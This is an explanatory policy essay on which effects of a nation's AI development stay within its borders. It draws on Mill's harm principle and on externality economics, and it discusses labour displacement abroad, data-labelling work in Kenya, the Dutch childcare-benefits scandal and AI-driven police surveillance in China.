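# Which Effects of a Nation's AI Development Stay Within Its Borders

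## What it means for an effect to stay within a country's borders

National AI development is the research, training, testing, release and use of artificial intelligence (AI) in a country or under its authority, by the state or by firms. A contained effect of this development is one that falls almost wholly on people inside the country that made the choice. For example, when a city's police adopt a system that matches faces to a watchlist, almost everyone it scans lives or works nearby. A cross-border externality is a cost or benefit that one country's choice places on people elsewhere who had no part in it. A company may create one by publishing an AI model for anyone to download, since the people affected may live anywhere.

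Governments often treat AI as a matter for their own people to decide. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented this as the United States' view at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that AI governance has to serve particular people with particular needs, "and so it must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He said his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI and warned delegates against international efforts that sacrifice "national self-determination". On the morning of the speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had presented a new UN expert panel on AI as a step toward human control of the technology (AFP, 2026).

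Kratsios had taken the same position at the UN General Assembly the previous September, according to Axios (2025). No other country joined him there, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The other governments mostly called for cooperation, but much of what they wanted was help closing the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they saw AI's harms as crossing borders.

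The reasons Kratsios gives in his New Delhi speech mostly concern who makes good decisions about AI. He holds that central control is bureaucratic, that a focus on speculative risks entrenches incumbent firms and shuts developing countries out, and that countries have different needs. All of this could be true even if AI's harms crossed every border. The speech's one figure relevant to who would bear those harms is that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms log on from outside the United States.

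### Mill's distinction

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the best-known case for leaving people to their own business. Mill argued that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, and that others may plead with him for his own good but may not force him. This rule protects conduct that affects only the person himself, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". Solitary drinking is an example of the first kind, and a boxing match between two willing adults is an example of the second. From here on, a self-regarding choice means one whose direct consequences fall on the chooser, or on others only with their free consent.

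Mill himself raised the obvious objection that nobody lives in isolation. A drinker's children may go hungry, his creditors may go unpaid, and his neighbours see his bad example. If harm to others justifies interference, and everything a person does affects others somehow, then no act is protected. James Fitzjames Stephen, an English judge, pressed this objection in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He wrote that dividing acts into those that regard oneself and those that regard others is like dividing them into acts that happen in time and acts that happen in space, though every act happens in both.

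Mill replied that only some effects count. By "only himself" he meant effects that fall on the person "directly, and in the first instance", and he conceded that these may go on to touch others. Conduct loses its protection when it breaks a definite duty to identifiable people. On this view, society should not punish a man just for being drunk, but it should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. A father who spends the rent on drink has wronged his family, and he would have wronged them just as much by putting the money into a prudent investment. The philosopher J. C. Rees, in "A Re-Reading of Mill on Liberty" (1960), generalized the point by distinguishing affecting a person from affecting that person's interests. Whether something affects a person may depend only on how sensitive they are, while their interests depend on some shared standard of what people may legitimately claim.

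Counting only effects on interests that give people a claim means someone has to decide which interests those are, and societies disagree. Many cases are still clear. If one country lets software mark school essays, teachers across the border may be appalled, but being upset gives them no claim against the policy. If a firm releases a hacking tool and criminals use it to lock a foreign hospital's records, the hospital does have a claim, because it has lost something that practically every legal system protects. A foreign translator whose clients leave for a cheaper machine is a harder case, because she has lost real income, but it is hard to name anything of hers that the machine's makers took.

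### When the agent is a nation

Mill wrote mainly about individuals, but one passage of *On Liberty* concerns a whole community, the Mormon settlers of Utah. He thought polygamy was a bad institution, but he believed outsiders had no right to suppress it if the settlers met two conditions. They had to "commit no aggression on other nations" and allow "perfect freedom of departure to those who are dissatisfied with their ways".

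The second condition is needed because members of a community can disagree with its decisions. When a person takes a risk with his own health, he is also the one who suffers if it goes badly. When a government decides that software will choose which neighbourhoods the police patrol, few of the people the police stop may have had a part in the decision. Even if every consequence were contained within the country, the choice would not be self-regarding in Mill's sense, because many of the people who bear the consequences never consented. Showing that the effects are contained answers a foreigner's objection, but a citizen who was outvoted needs a different answer, and leaving the country is a difficult remedy.

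A nation also acts through firms. When a company trains and releases a model, the state may have subsidised the work, licensed it, tolerated it or failed to notice it. Other companies then build products on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes how this blurs responsibility, because developers, application builders, deployers and users each hold part of it and outsiders can seldom trace a harm to one design choice. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that AI development itself crosses borders. A model may depend on chips from one country and a data centre in another, while the company has its head office in a third.

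The definition of national AI development treats what firms do under a state's authority as part of the national choice, on the ground that the state could have forbidden it. A fair objection is that governments cannot foresee or police everything their companies do, and that a country is not at fault for what it could not prevent. This is a reason to ask, for each effect, whether the source country could have stopped it.

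Receiving countries are just as internally divided. A government may welcome a foreign service that many of its citizens want kept out, or ban one that they use every day. Its agreement is therefore a poor substitute for the consent of the people who would bear the harm. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in making it, so those people should have a say regardless of what their government had signed.

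### Models, weights and agents

Whether anyone can stop an AI system at a border depends on technical facts about the system, and a few terms describe most of those facts.

- A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, answering questions and producing computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given date, so the label keeps moving to newer models.
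- A model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that fix how it turns an input into an output. Many developers keep the weights on servers under their control and sell access. They can then refuse a customer or shut off a whole country.
- The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from open source, a stricter standard under which the developer also releases components such as code and training data.
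- Distillation is the training of one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher") in order to copy part of its ability. The copier needs access to the teacher's answers and can do without its weights.
- An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. Often a human checks little or nothing along the way.

Race pressure is the incentive that one country's progress gives others to move faster or to spend less on safety. Bengio and colleagues describe how a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own industry, particularly if it believes that other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Because race pressure works through what one government believes about another, it can affect other countries even when no file, signal or shipment crosses a border.

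### Effects that work through prices

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside the decision that produced it. The standard worry is that the decision-maker ignores it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't bear, so the developer has too little reason to spend money on preventing it. The problem is worse when the victim lives abroad, because the developer's government also has less reason to care.

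Economists distinguish pecuniary externalities, which affect others only through market prices, from other externalities. Losing a customer or having to pay more for a chip are examples. The distinction goes back to Jacob Viner's 1931 work on cost curves. Suppose a boom in data-centre building in country A raises the price of an AI chip from $30,000 to $33,000. A university in country B that buys 100 chips now pays $300,000 more, and the seller receives $300,000 more. The money has been transferred, and the world as a whole has lost nothing on those 100 chips. If the university buys only 80, the other 20 go to somebody who was willing to pay the higher price. But if a software flaw wipes out $300,000 worth of the university's records, no one gains a matching amount, so the world as a whole loses that value.

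By that reasoning, a pecuniary externality does not show that a market has failed, and a government that tried to prevent all of them would have to forbid competition. Mill reached a similar conclusion on moral grounds in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. He observed that whoever wins a contest or succeeds in an overcrowded profession profits from the disappointment of others, and that society gives the losers no right to be spared it unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. On this view, a translator who loses clients to a machine has suffered a misfortune but has not been wronged, unless the machine's makers did something to her besides compete.

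A transfer nets out to zero only if one adds up gains and losses across the whole world and counts a dollar the same for everyone. Inside one country, a government can tax the winners and support the losers, but country B's government cannot use the chip seller's profits to support the university if the seller pays its taxes elsewhere. The efficiency result can also fail, because Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, such as insurance against losing one's trade, price effects alone can leave an economy worse off than it needed to be. Pecuniary effects should therefore have a separate line in the accounts, rather than being entered as zero or added to the damage from stolen records, which is a different kind of harm.

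### Four questions and two measures

Four questions, devised for the present purpose and drawn from no published framework, will sort the effects of national AI development:

1. By what path does the effect leave the country?
2. How large is it abroad?
3. Can the source country stop it?
4. Can the receiving country refuse it at tolerable cost?

The path an effect takes across a border matters because it distinguishes damage to a hospital from a competitor's lost business. It also shows where someone could intervene, which differs for a cloud service, a published file and a rise in chip prices. A government's ability to contain an effect can change over time. It can forbid a company to publish a model's weights, but it can't recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

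The fourth question applies Mill's test of consent to countries. If a state can easily keep an effect out and lets it in anyway, the source country has some ground for treating the effect as accepted. This holds only if the burden of keeping it out is tolerable. A state can easily block one website, but a state that can protect itself only by leaving the internet has no real choice. Kratsios told his audience that complete technological self-containment "is unrealistic for any country". He meant this as a reason to buy American technology early, but it is equally a reason to doubt that every country that buys it does so freely.

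A country has a strong claim to decide alone when the effect abroad is small or other countries can easily refuse it. Its claim is weakest when the effect is large and it could stop the effect but the countries receiving it cannot. If neither side can stop the effect, there is little left to decide alone, and both have a reason to prepare together.

Two simple measures help with the second question. Write H_home for the size of a harm inside the source country and H_abroad for its size everywhere else. Then:

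share abroad = H_abroad / (H_home + H_abroad)

expected harm abroad = p × H_abroad

Here p is the probability that the harm happens at all. The share measures how far an effect is contained, but not how much foreigners stand to lose. Two invented cases show the difference. In one, a translation app sold in two neighbouring countries misreads medicine labels. In the other, the AI system that runs a country's electricity grid fails, and the blackout spreads a little way over the border.

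| Invented case | Harm at home | Harm abroad | Share abroad | p | Expected harm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation app misreads labels | $6 million | $4 million | 40% | 0.9 | $3.6 million |
| Grid system fails | $19 billion | $1 billion | 5% | 0.02 | $20 million |

The neighbours can expect more than five times as much harm from the grid failure as from the app, even though 95 per cent of the grid failure's damage stays at home. This comparison already accounts for the fact that the app will almost certainly go wrong and the grid will probably be fine. The app would be the larger expected harm to the neighbours only if the probability of a grid failure were below 0.36 per cent, about 1 in 280.

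The share of harm that falls abroad does not depend on how likely the harm is, because the probability multiplies every term in the fraction and cancels. The share does depend on the size of the country as well as on the technology. If harm were spread in proportion to users, a country with 1 per cent of a product's users would have a share abroad of 99 per cent for any flaw in the product. For the American platforms that Kratsios described, the share would be above 75 per cent, though those users chose to log on, and Mill's clause on consent covers the harm they knowingly accepted. The fraction must also exclude benefits. If a project brings a gain of 50 at home and a harm of 10 abroad, counting the gain as a negative harm gives 10 / (−50 + 10), or minus 25 per cent, which is meaningless.

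Expected harm treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion, but a small country that the larger loss would ruin has good reason to consider the gamble worse. Expected harm is also hard to calculate for most AI risks, because systematic data on the frequency and severity of the harms are limited, according to Bengio and colleagues. The formulas are mostly useful for keeping two questions separate and for estimating rough orders of magnitude.

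### Which areas of AI policy call for international handling

Researchers in AI governance have asked the related question of which parts of AI policy countries should handle together. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examined nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models. It judged each by four factors that give states a reason to act internationally: cross-border externalities; regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to wherever the rules are loosest; uneven governance capacity, since some states lack the staff and skills to oversee AI by themselves; and interoperability, the need for national rules and standards to fit together.

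Five areas came out with strong benefits from international handling:

- oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power
- content provenance, meaning ways to establish where a piece of media came from and whether AI made it
- model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it fails
- incident monitoring, the collection of reports on AI failures and misuse
- risk management protocols

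Dennis and colleagues found lower or mixed benefits in the other four areas: data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution, and bias mitigation.

The pattern makes sense, at least for the clearer cases. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education in many countries, and that a single fault can propagate to every application built on the same model. Other countries can therefore learn from a failure that one country records, and they don't have to repeat a careful test that it has already done. The effects of bias plausibly stay more within a country's borders. Countries differ greatly in which groups the law protects and what counts as unfair treatment of them, and a hiring tool that discriminates in one labour market does most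 of its damage there.

The verdicts, however, are judgments about the benefits of joint action based on four factors together, and do not measure what share of an area's effects falls abroad. An area can therefore rate low even though its effects cross borders freely. When a state restricts who may buy advanced chips, for example, the buyers it turns away live abroad, and the purpose of the policy is to affect them. The benefits of international handling may still be mixed, perhaps because states that use chips as leverage over their rivals will not want to share control. Conversely, a regulator with few staff may gain a lot from joint testing even if a model's harms would all have stayed at home.

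The Centre for Future Generations, one of the project's partner institutes, drew a firmer conclusion. Its short summary of the study, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, recommends that the four lower or mixed areas remain under national governance or be internationalised less. The label "lower or mixed" only weakly supports this recommendation, because a mixed area may contain one part that needs joint rules and another that does not. Data privacy is plausibly one such area, since how a hospital stores its patients' records is largely a domestic question until a foreign company trains a model on them.

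In their 2026 synthesis, Bengio and colleagues observe that AI systems may cause harm far from where they were built or trained, because developers build them in one jurisdiction and firms deploy them in others. Without strong coordination, they add, countries find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities, arbitrage, uneven capacity and incompatible standards. The 2024 study lists the same four factors in the same order, but the match should not count as independent confirmation, because Stephen Clare is the study's second author and a lead writer of the synthesis.

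The 2026 synthesis discusses the drawbacks of coordination more openly. Coordination constrains national sovereignty and reduces experimentation, because countries under a common rule cannot try different ones and compare the results. Negotiations among governments with different priorities can take a long time, and a common framework may fit badly with a country's own economy, culture and institutions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that where coordination is needed, and in what form, remains unsettled. This gives some support to the position Kratsios took in New Delhi, because local rules have advantages and there is little reason to give them up when an effect stays within a country's borders.

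Purely national rules have drawbacks too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) says developers may decline to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable, which would leave people there without the technology. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a legal study, treats cross-border harm as built into AI supply chains and likely to grow more frequent and severe, because AI is deployed worldwide, its data infrastructure spans countries, and states are unequally able to develop and oversee it. If that is right, contained effects are the exception. But a general claim about supply chains cannot establish how much of a particular harm occurs abroad, and that may differ greatly between a hiring tool and a hacking tool. The same study finds that the law on the consequences of cross-border harm is underdeveloped, including who must compensate the victims and how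 to attribute responsibility.

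## Jobs, wages and income

Most people work in the country where they live, under its labour law, and pay tax to its government. When an employer whose whole staff is local, such as a town council, replaces some of them with software, the income is therefore lost mostly within that country. Larger companies often buy work from abroad, particularly work that people can deliver by phone or over the internet. Language models can do a good deal of this work, so using them can also reduce incomes in other countries.

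### How automation changes jobs and pay

Suppose an accounting firm employs 100 bookkeepers and software takes over 40 per cent of their hours. If the firm has as much work as before, it needs 60 bookkeepers. But its costs have fallen, and if it passes some of the saving on to clients, they may order more. If orders rise by 20 per cent, the firm needs 72 bookkeepers. Orders would have to rise by 67 per cent for it to need all 100 again.

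The firm can get from 100 employees to 72 by dismissing people or by not replacing those who leave. Not replacing them is cheaper and causes less trouble, so the first to lose are often people the firm would have hired, whom layoff counts don't include. They look for other work, and if many do so at once, they push down pay in the jobs they can get. Meanwhile, the clients spend their savings on other things, which creates jobs, though perhaps in another town and for people with other skills. These jobs may also come later. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) studies the delay by separating employment at existing firms from employment at new ones across 84 American industries between 1978 and 1998.

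AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that if AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people do it, and they may earn more. If it takes over the expert parts, they argued, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024) that AI may affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies. It may make workers more productive in roughly half of those jobs and lower demand for workers in the other half.

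Most of the remedies for these losses are national. The bookkeepers' own government can tax the firm's higher profits, pay unemployment benefits and fund retraining, and it already has the tax records and job centres to do so. *Gen-AI*, an IMF staff note (Cazzaniga, 2024), advises advanced economies to help workers move between jobs and protect those who lose out, and a government can do both without another country's permission.

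### American evidence on young workers

The most detailed evidence of such losses concerns young workers in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations in five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

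Some details of the data are consistent with AI as a cause. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI instead of working alongside it. It also persists when technology firms are excluded. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive rather than causal, and some of their checks weaken the case. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9 after they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. In a national government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data for a comparable period.

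Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. It makes new employees harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms have less reason to hire beginners. It is also most common in the occupations most exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate models, a large (two-standard-deviation) increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same model, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

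The timing also gives some support to the remote-work explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the decline to about six months before ChatGPT's release. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to the payroll analysis, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth for exposed young workers in jobs that people cannot do from home. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler rely on online profiles and job advertisements. How much of the decline AI caused is unsettled.

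*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment in the US government's household survey for June to August 2026. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports that the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3 per cent, within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent for the previous four summers. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

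This can be true even if AI has closed off some careers, because a graduate who wanted to program and now manages a shop is still employed. Fairlie and Wu's comparison of graduates with young people without degrees may also understate the harm if AI hurt both groups. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that in exposed occupations the decline fell on young workers without a degree.

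All these American figures leave out foreign contractors. ADP's records cover American payrolls and the household survey covers American residents, so neither would show an American bank cancelling a contract with a call centre in Manila.

### Adoption abroad and outsourced services

One way a country's AI can lead to job losses abroad is through foreign employers' decisions to use it. A British bank, for example, may use an American model to draft reports and take on fewer trainees. The bank makes that decision under British law, and Britain can choose whether to regulate or tax such use, or compensate the people affected. The junior share of hiring fell in all four countries that Lambert and Schindler studied, and even if AI caused the whole fall, much of it would result from domestic employers' decisions like this one. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites International Labour Organization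 figures showing that youth unemployment has risen in eight of the world's eleven subregions since 2023, but also the European Central Bank's view that there is not yet enough evidence to attribute the pattern to AI.

Outsourced work is different because companies in one country make decisions about jobs in another. The Philippine government, for example, can't require an American bank to renew its contract. Many jobs depend on such contracts. India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025, according to its trade association, Nasscom, and earned most of its revenue from exports. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion in revenue, roughly 8 per cent of the country's output.

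Neither industry had collapsed by 2025. In India, however, net hiring fell from about 450,000 people in the year to March 2022 to about 60,000 in the year to March 2024, and recovered only to about 126,000 the following year. Clients' demand had weakened after a pandemic boom, so AI is at most part of the reason. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest technology employer, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2 per cent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed mismatched skills and denied that AI had made the workers unnecessary. Such statements are weak evidence either way, because companies have reasons to understate AI's effects when they sell labour and to overstate them when they sell AI.

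AI can also help the contractors' workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved by about 30 per cent. A contractor with more productive staff can win business from rivals. But if the number of problems stays the same, a 15 per cent gain means it needs 13 per cent fewer agents.

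Freelancers who sell work online have less protection than employees, since a client can stop buying without ending a contract. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Another study found that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent. Buyers and sellers on these platforms often live in different countries.

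Automation can also bring work back from abroad, because cheap foreign labour matters less once a task needs little labour. The better evidence comes from factories. Marius Faber (2020) found that robots in the United States reduced employment in the Mexican regions that competed with them. But Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers (2023) found that industries in rich countries bought more from poorer countries as they adopted robots, because they produced more and needed more inputs. A support centre buys few physical inputs, so automating services may increase imports less.

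### Data-labelling work

AI development also creates jobs abroad. Developers train models on the judgments of people who label images, rate answers and mark harmful text, and often hire these workers through contractors in lower-income countries. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers for the contractor Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI, some of it describing sexual abuse and violence. Workers told the magazine that the material had caused them lasting distress.

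The wages are a benefit that crosses the border, and low pay alone does not prove that the workers were wronged, since their alternatives may have paid less. Psychological injury, however, harms workers directly rather than through prices. Whether they accepted the risk depends on what the employer told them beforehand and whether they could afford to stop. Kenya has some power over working conditions because the employer and the work are on its territory. Its Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that content moderators, who do similar work, could sue Meta there. Kenya has much less power over whether the work continues. When the labelling platform Remotasks stopped operating in the country in 2024, its workers had little recourse.

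### Profits and tax bases

When a company replaces local staff with a foreign AI service, part of what it used to pay in wages leaves the country. Suppose a company in country B replaces a $1 million payroll with a $300,000 subscription, raising its profit by $700,000. If B taxes both wages and profits at 20 per cent, its revenue falls from $200,000 on the wages to $140,000 on the extra profit. The developer's home country may tax any profit the developer makes on the $300,000. B's total income still rises if the displaced workers find other jobs that together pay more than $300,000.

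B would have trouble taxing the developer. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, and a developer can sell access to a model without one. Some governments therefore tax the revenue of large digital companies instead. Canada had such a tax but cancelled it in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, so Canada did not freely accept the loss of revenue.

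### Whether poorer countries lose or only gain less

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), argued that AI could reverse gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. Many of these countries sell goods and services that are cheap because their labour is cheap. If machines elsewhere can do the same work, the price falls. A country that sold 100 million hours of support work at $10 an hour could buy $1 billion of imports. At $7 an hour, it would have to sell 43 per cent more hours to buy the same imports. The world may be richer overall, but the gains go to the machines' owners and their customers, whom the losing country often cannot tax. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore call for changes to global economic rules as well as national policies.

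Their argument is theoretical and concerns what could happen. The IMF's modelling projects milder effects. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) takes into account how much of each country group's work AI could affect, how ready its institutions and workers are, and whether it can get the technology. Over ten years in the model, world output rises by nearly 4 per cent if AI raises productivity a lot and by 1.3 per cent if it raises it a little. The United States gains 5.6 per cent in the first case and 1.9 per cent in the second, and advanced economies gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access to AI, the American gain is more than three times theirs. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, also finds that many emerging economies gain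 less in the short run.

In this model, poorer countries fall behind rich ones while their own output grows. This matters to anyone who thinks people abroad have a complaint only if they are worse off than before. The result does not refute Korinek and Stiglitz, because the model does not explicitly represent unemployment and divides each economy into only three sectors, so a Philippine call-centre worker losing her job would barely affect it. AI is estimated to affect up to 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 per cent in low-income countries, so most of the disruption may well occur in rich countries. However, a few poorer places that specialized in selling office work could be hit much harder than the average for their country group.

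### How much of a job loss falls abroad

Suppose a company in country A automates 1,000 support jobs, 600 on its own staff and 400 at a contractor in country B. By number of jobs, 40 per cent of the loss falls abroad, but that share changes a great deal when the loss is measured in money or hardship. Assume that the workers in A earn $40,000 a year, are out of work for six months and receive benefits worth half their pay, while the workers in B earn $8,000 a year, are out of work for a year and receive no benefits.

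| What is counted | Country A | Country B | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Yearly pay of those jobs | $24 million | $3.2 million | 12% |
| Workers' lost pay, after benefits | $6 million | $3.2 million | 35% |
| The same loss in years of the workers' own pay | 150 | 400 | 73% |

The foreign loss looks small in the second row because the foreign workers earned low wages. It looks large in the last row because each of them loses a full year's income, while each affected worker in A loses a quarter of a year's income. The third row omits the $6 million that A's taxpayers spend on benefits. None of these figures is the true share, but a government that quotes only the second row will greatly understate how much its firms' choices affect people abroad.

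The result also depends on whose choice one is measuring. If the company in A bought its model from a developer in country C, all 1,000 lost jobs are outside C. C's government could have blocked the sale, but the company decided to replace the workers, and A's laws allowed it.

### Competition, speed and dependence

The contractor's workers lose their income because a customer stopped buying, so the loss is a pecuniary externality. There is a good case for treating this as ordinary competition. The company in A keeps its word if it pays for the service until the contract ends. Many of the jobs now in Manila and Bengaluru went there because foreign companies stopped employing people at home. If losing work to a cheaper supplier gave workers a right to stop the change, the American and British workers who lost theirs first could have kept those jobs from moving to Asia.

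AI could eliminate so many outsourced jobs so quickly that the places that depend on them would struggle to adjust. A client can end a support contract in months, but a city that has spent twenty years training people for call centres will need years to find another trade. One new model can also affect many clients at once, so a worker laid off when one firm loses a contract may find that neighbouring firms have lost theirs too. The Philippines would have trouble absorbing a rapid loss of an industry worth 8 per cent of its output. Its government has less money for benefits and retraining than the governments of the countries where its customers are based, and it would lose tax revenue just when it needed to spend more.

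Speed and dependence make the loss worse, but they do not show that anyone acted wrongly. A better product that succeeds in one year is as fair as one that takes ten. Speed and dependence are better reasons for a duty to reduce the harm than for a right to prevent it. Governments already draw this distinction at home. American law lets a large employer close a plant but generally requires 60 days' notice, a right it does not give to a foreign contractor's staff. The European Union goes further and uses its common budget to help retrain workers after mass redundancies in any member state. But its members share a budget and a parliament, and A and B may share neither.

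On this view, B's workers can reasonably ask for notice and some help adjusting, but they can't demand a vote on whether A's company may use AI. They have a stronger complaint if A did more than compete, such as threatening tariffs to stop B from taxing profits to pay for retraining.

The comparison with ordinary competition also assumes that displaced workers can find something else to sell. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. But a financial loss above $100 billion, only about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, was enough to count as a catastrophe. If AI did make most human labour much less valuable, a country with little else to export could not recover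 by retraining its workers, and it would be much harder to argue that its losses were the normal result of trade. American payroll data to June 2026 show nothing on that scale, and total employment was still growing.

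## Surveillance, policing and automated public decisions

When a government uses AI to watch people or judge benefit claims, the direct effects stay largely at home, because police forces and benefit offices deal mostly with people who live in the country. The effects cross borders when a supplier sells the same tools to other governments, or when a state uses them to track people who have left.

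### How AI surveillance works

A surveillance system starts by collecting data, such as camera footage, phone locations, travel bookings and online posts. Software then links the data to particular people. Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists stored for people being sought or monitored. If two lists are similar enough, it reports a match. Other software may combine matches with police or tax records to predict what someone will do, such as attend a banned march. Finally, an official acts on the result by stopping the person, questioning them or withholding a payment.

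Identification mistakes can affect anyone who passes the camera. Suppose cameras at a railway station scan 100,000 people a day, 20 of whom are on a watchlist. If the system recognizes 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the others, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Police who act on every alert will stop more than five innocent people for each wanted one.

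A state has most of the powers it needs for surveillance and policing only on its own territory. There it can put cameras in the streets, order phone companies to hand over records, compare faces with residents' identity card photographs, and arrest people. Its police can read what a foreigner abroad posts online, but they usually have no identity photograph of that person and can't send officers to their home. Tourists and migrants are under the same surveillance as everyone else while they are in the country.

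### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International described the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. A civil servant reviewed the claims with the highest scores but received no explanation for the scores.

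If officials found a fault, even a missing signature, they could demand the whole year's benefit back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials initially counted about 26,000 wrongly accused parents. The authorities placed more than 1,000 children from affected families in care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only part of the cause. Fraud investigators also pursued all the customers of particular childcare agencies, without needing a risk score. The rule that a family could lose everything over a small fault came from a strict reading of the law, which the courts upheld for years. With a perfectly fair model, a different set of families would have faced the same ruinous demands.

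Almost all the harm stayed in the Netherlands. The families lived there, the Dutch parliament investigated, and Dutch taxpayers are paying the compensation. This fits Dennis and colleagues' judgment that handling bias internationally brings lower or mixed benefits. But parents without Dutch nationality, whom the model was more likely to flag, could not vote in parliamentary elections. Describing the system as a matter for the Dutch people to decide would therefore leave out some of those it harmed most.

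### Police purchases and protest in China

The most detailed evidence on AI and the control of protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. Police and other public-security agencies signed 28,023 contracts with these firms. One, from a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people, roughly the province's population.

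Police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so places with more AI might have more protests even if the technology works. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using variation in local weather. Certain weather conditions make a protest more likely on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and police purchases don't affect the weather. The researchers could therefore test whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more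 facial recognition.

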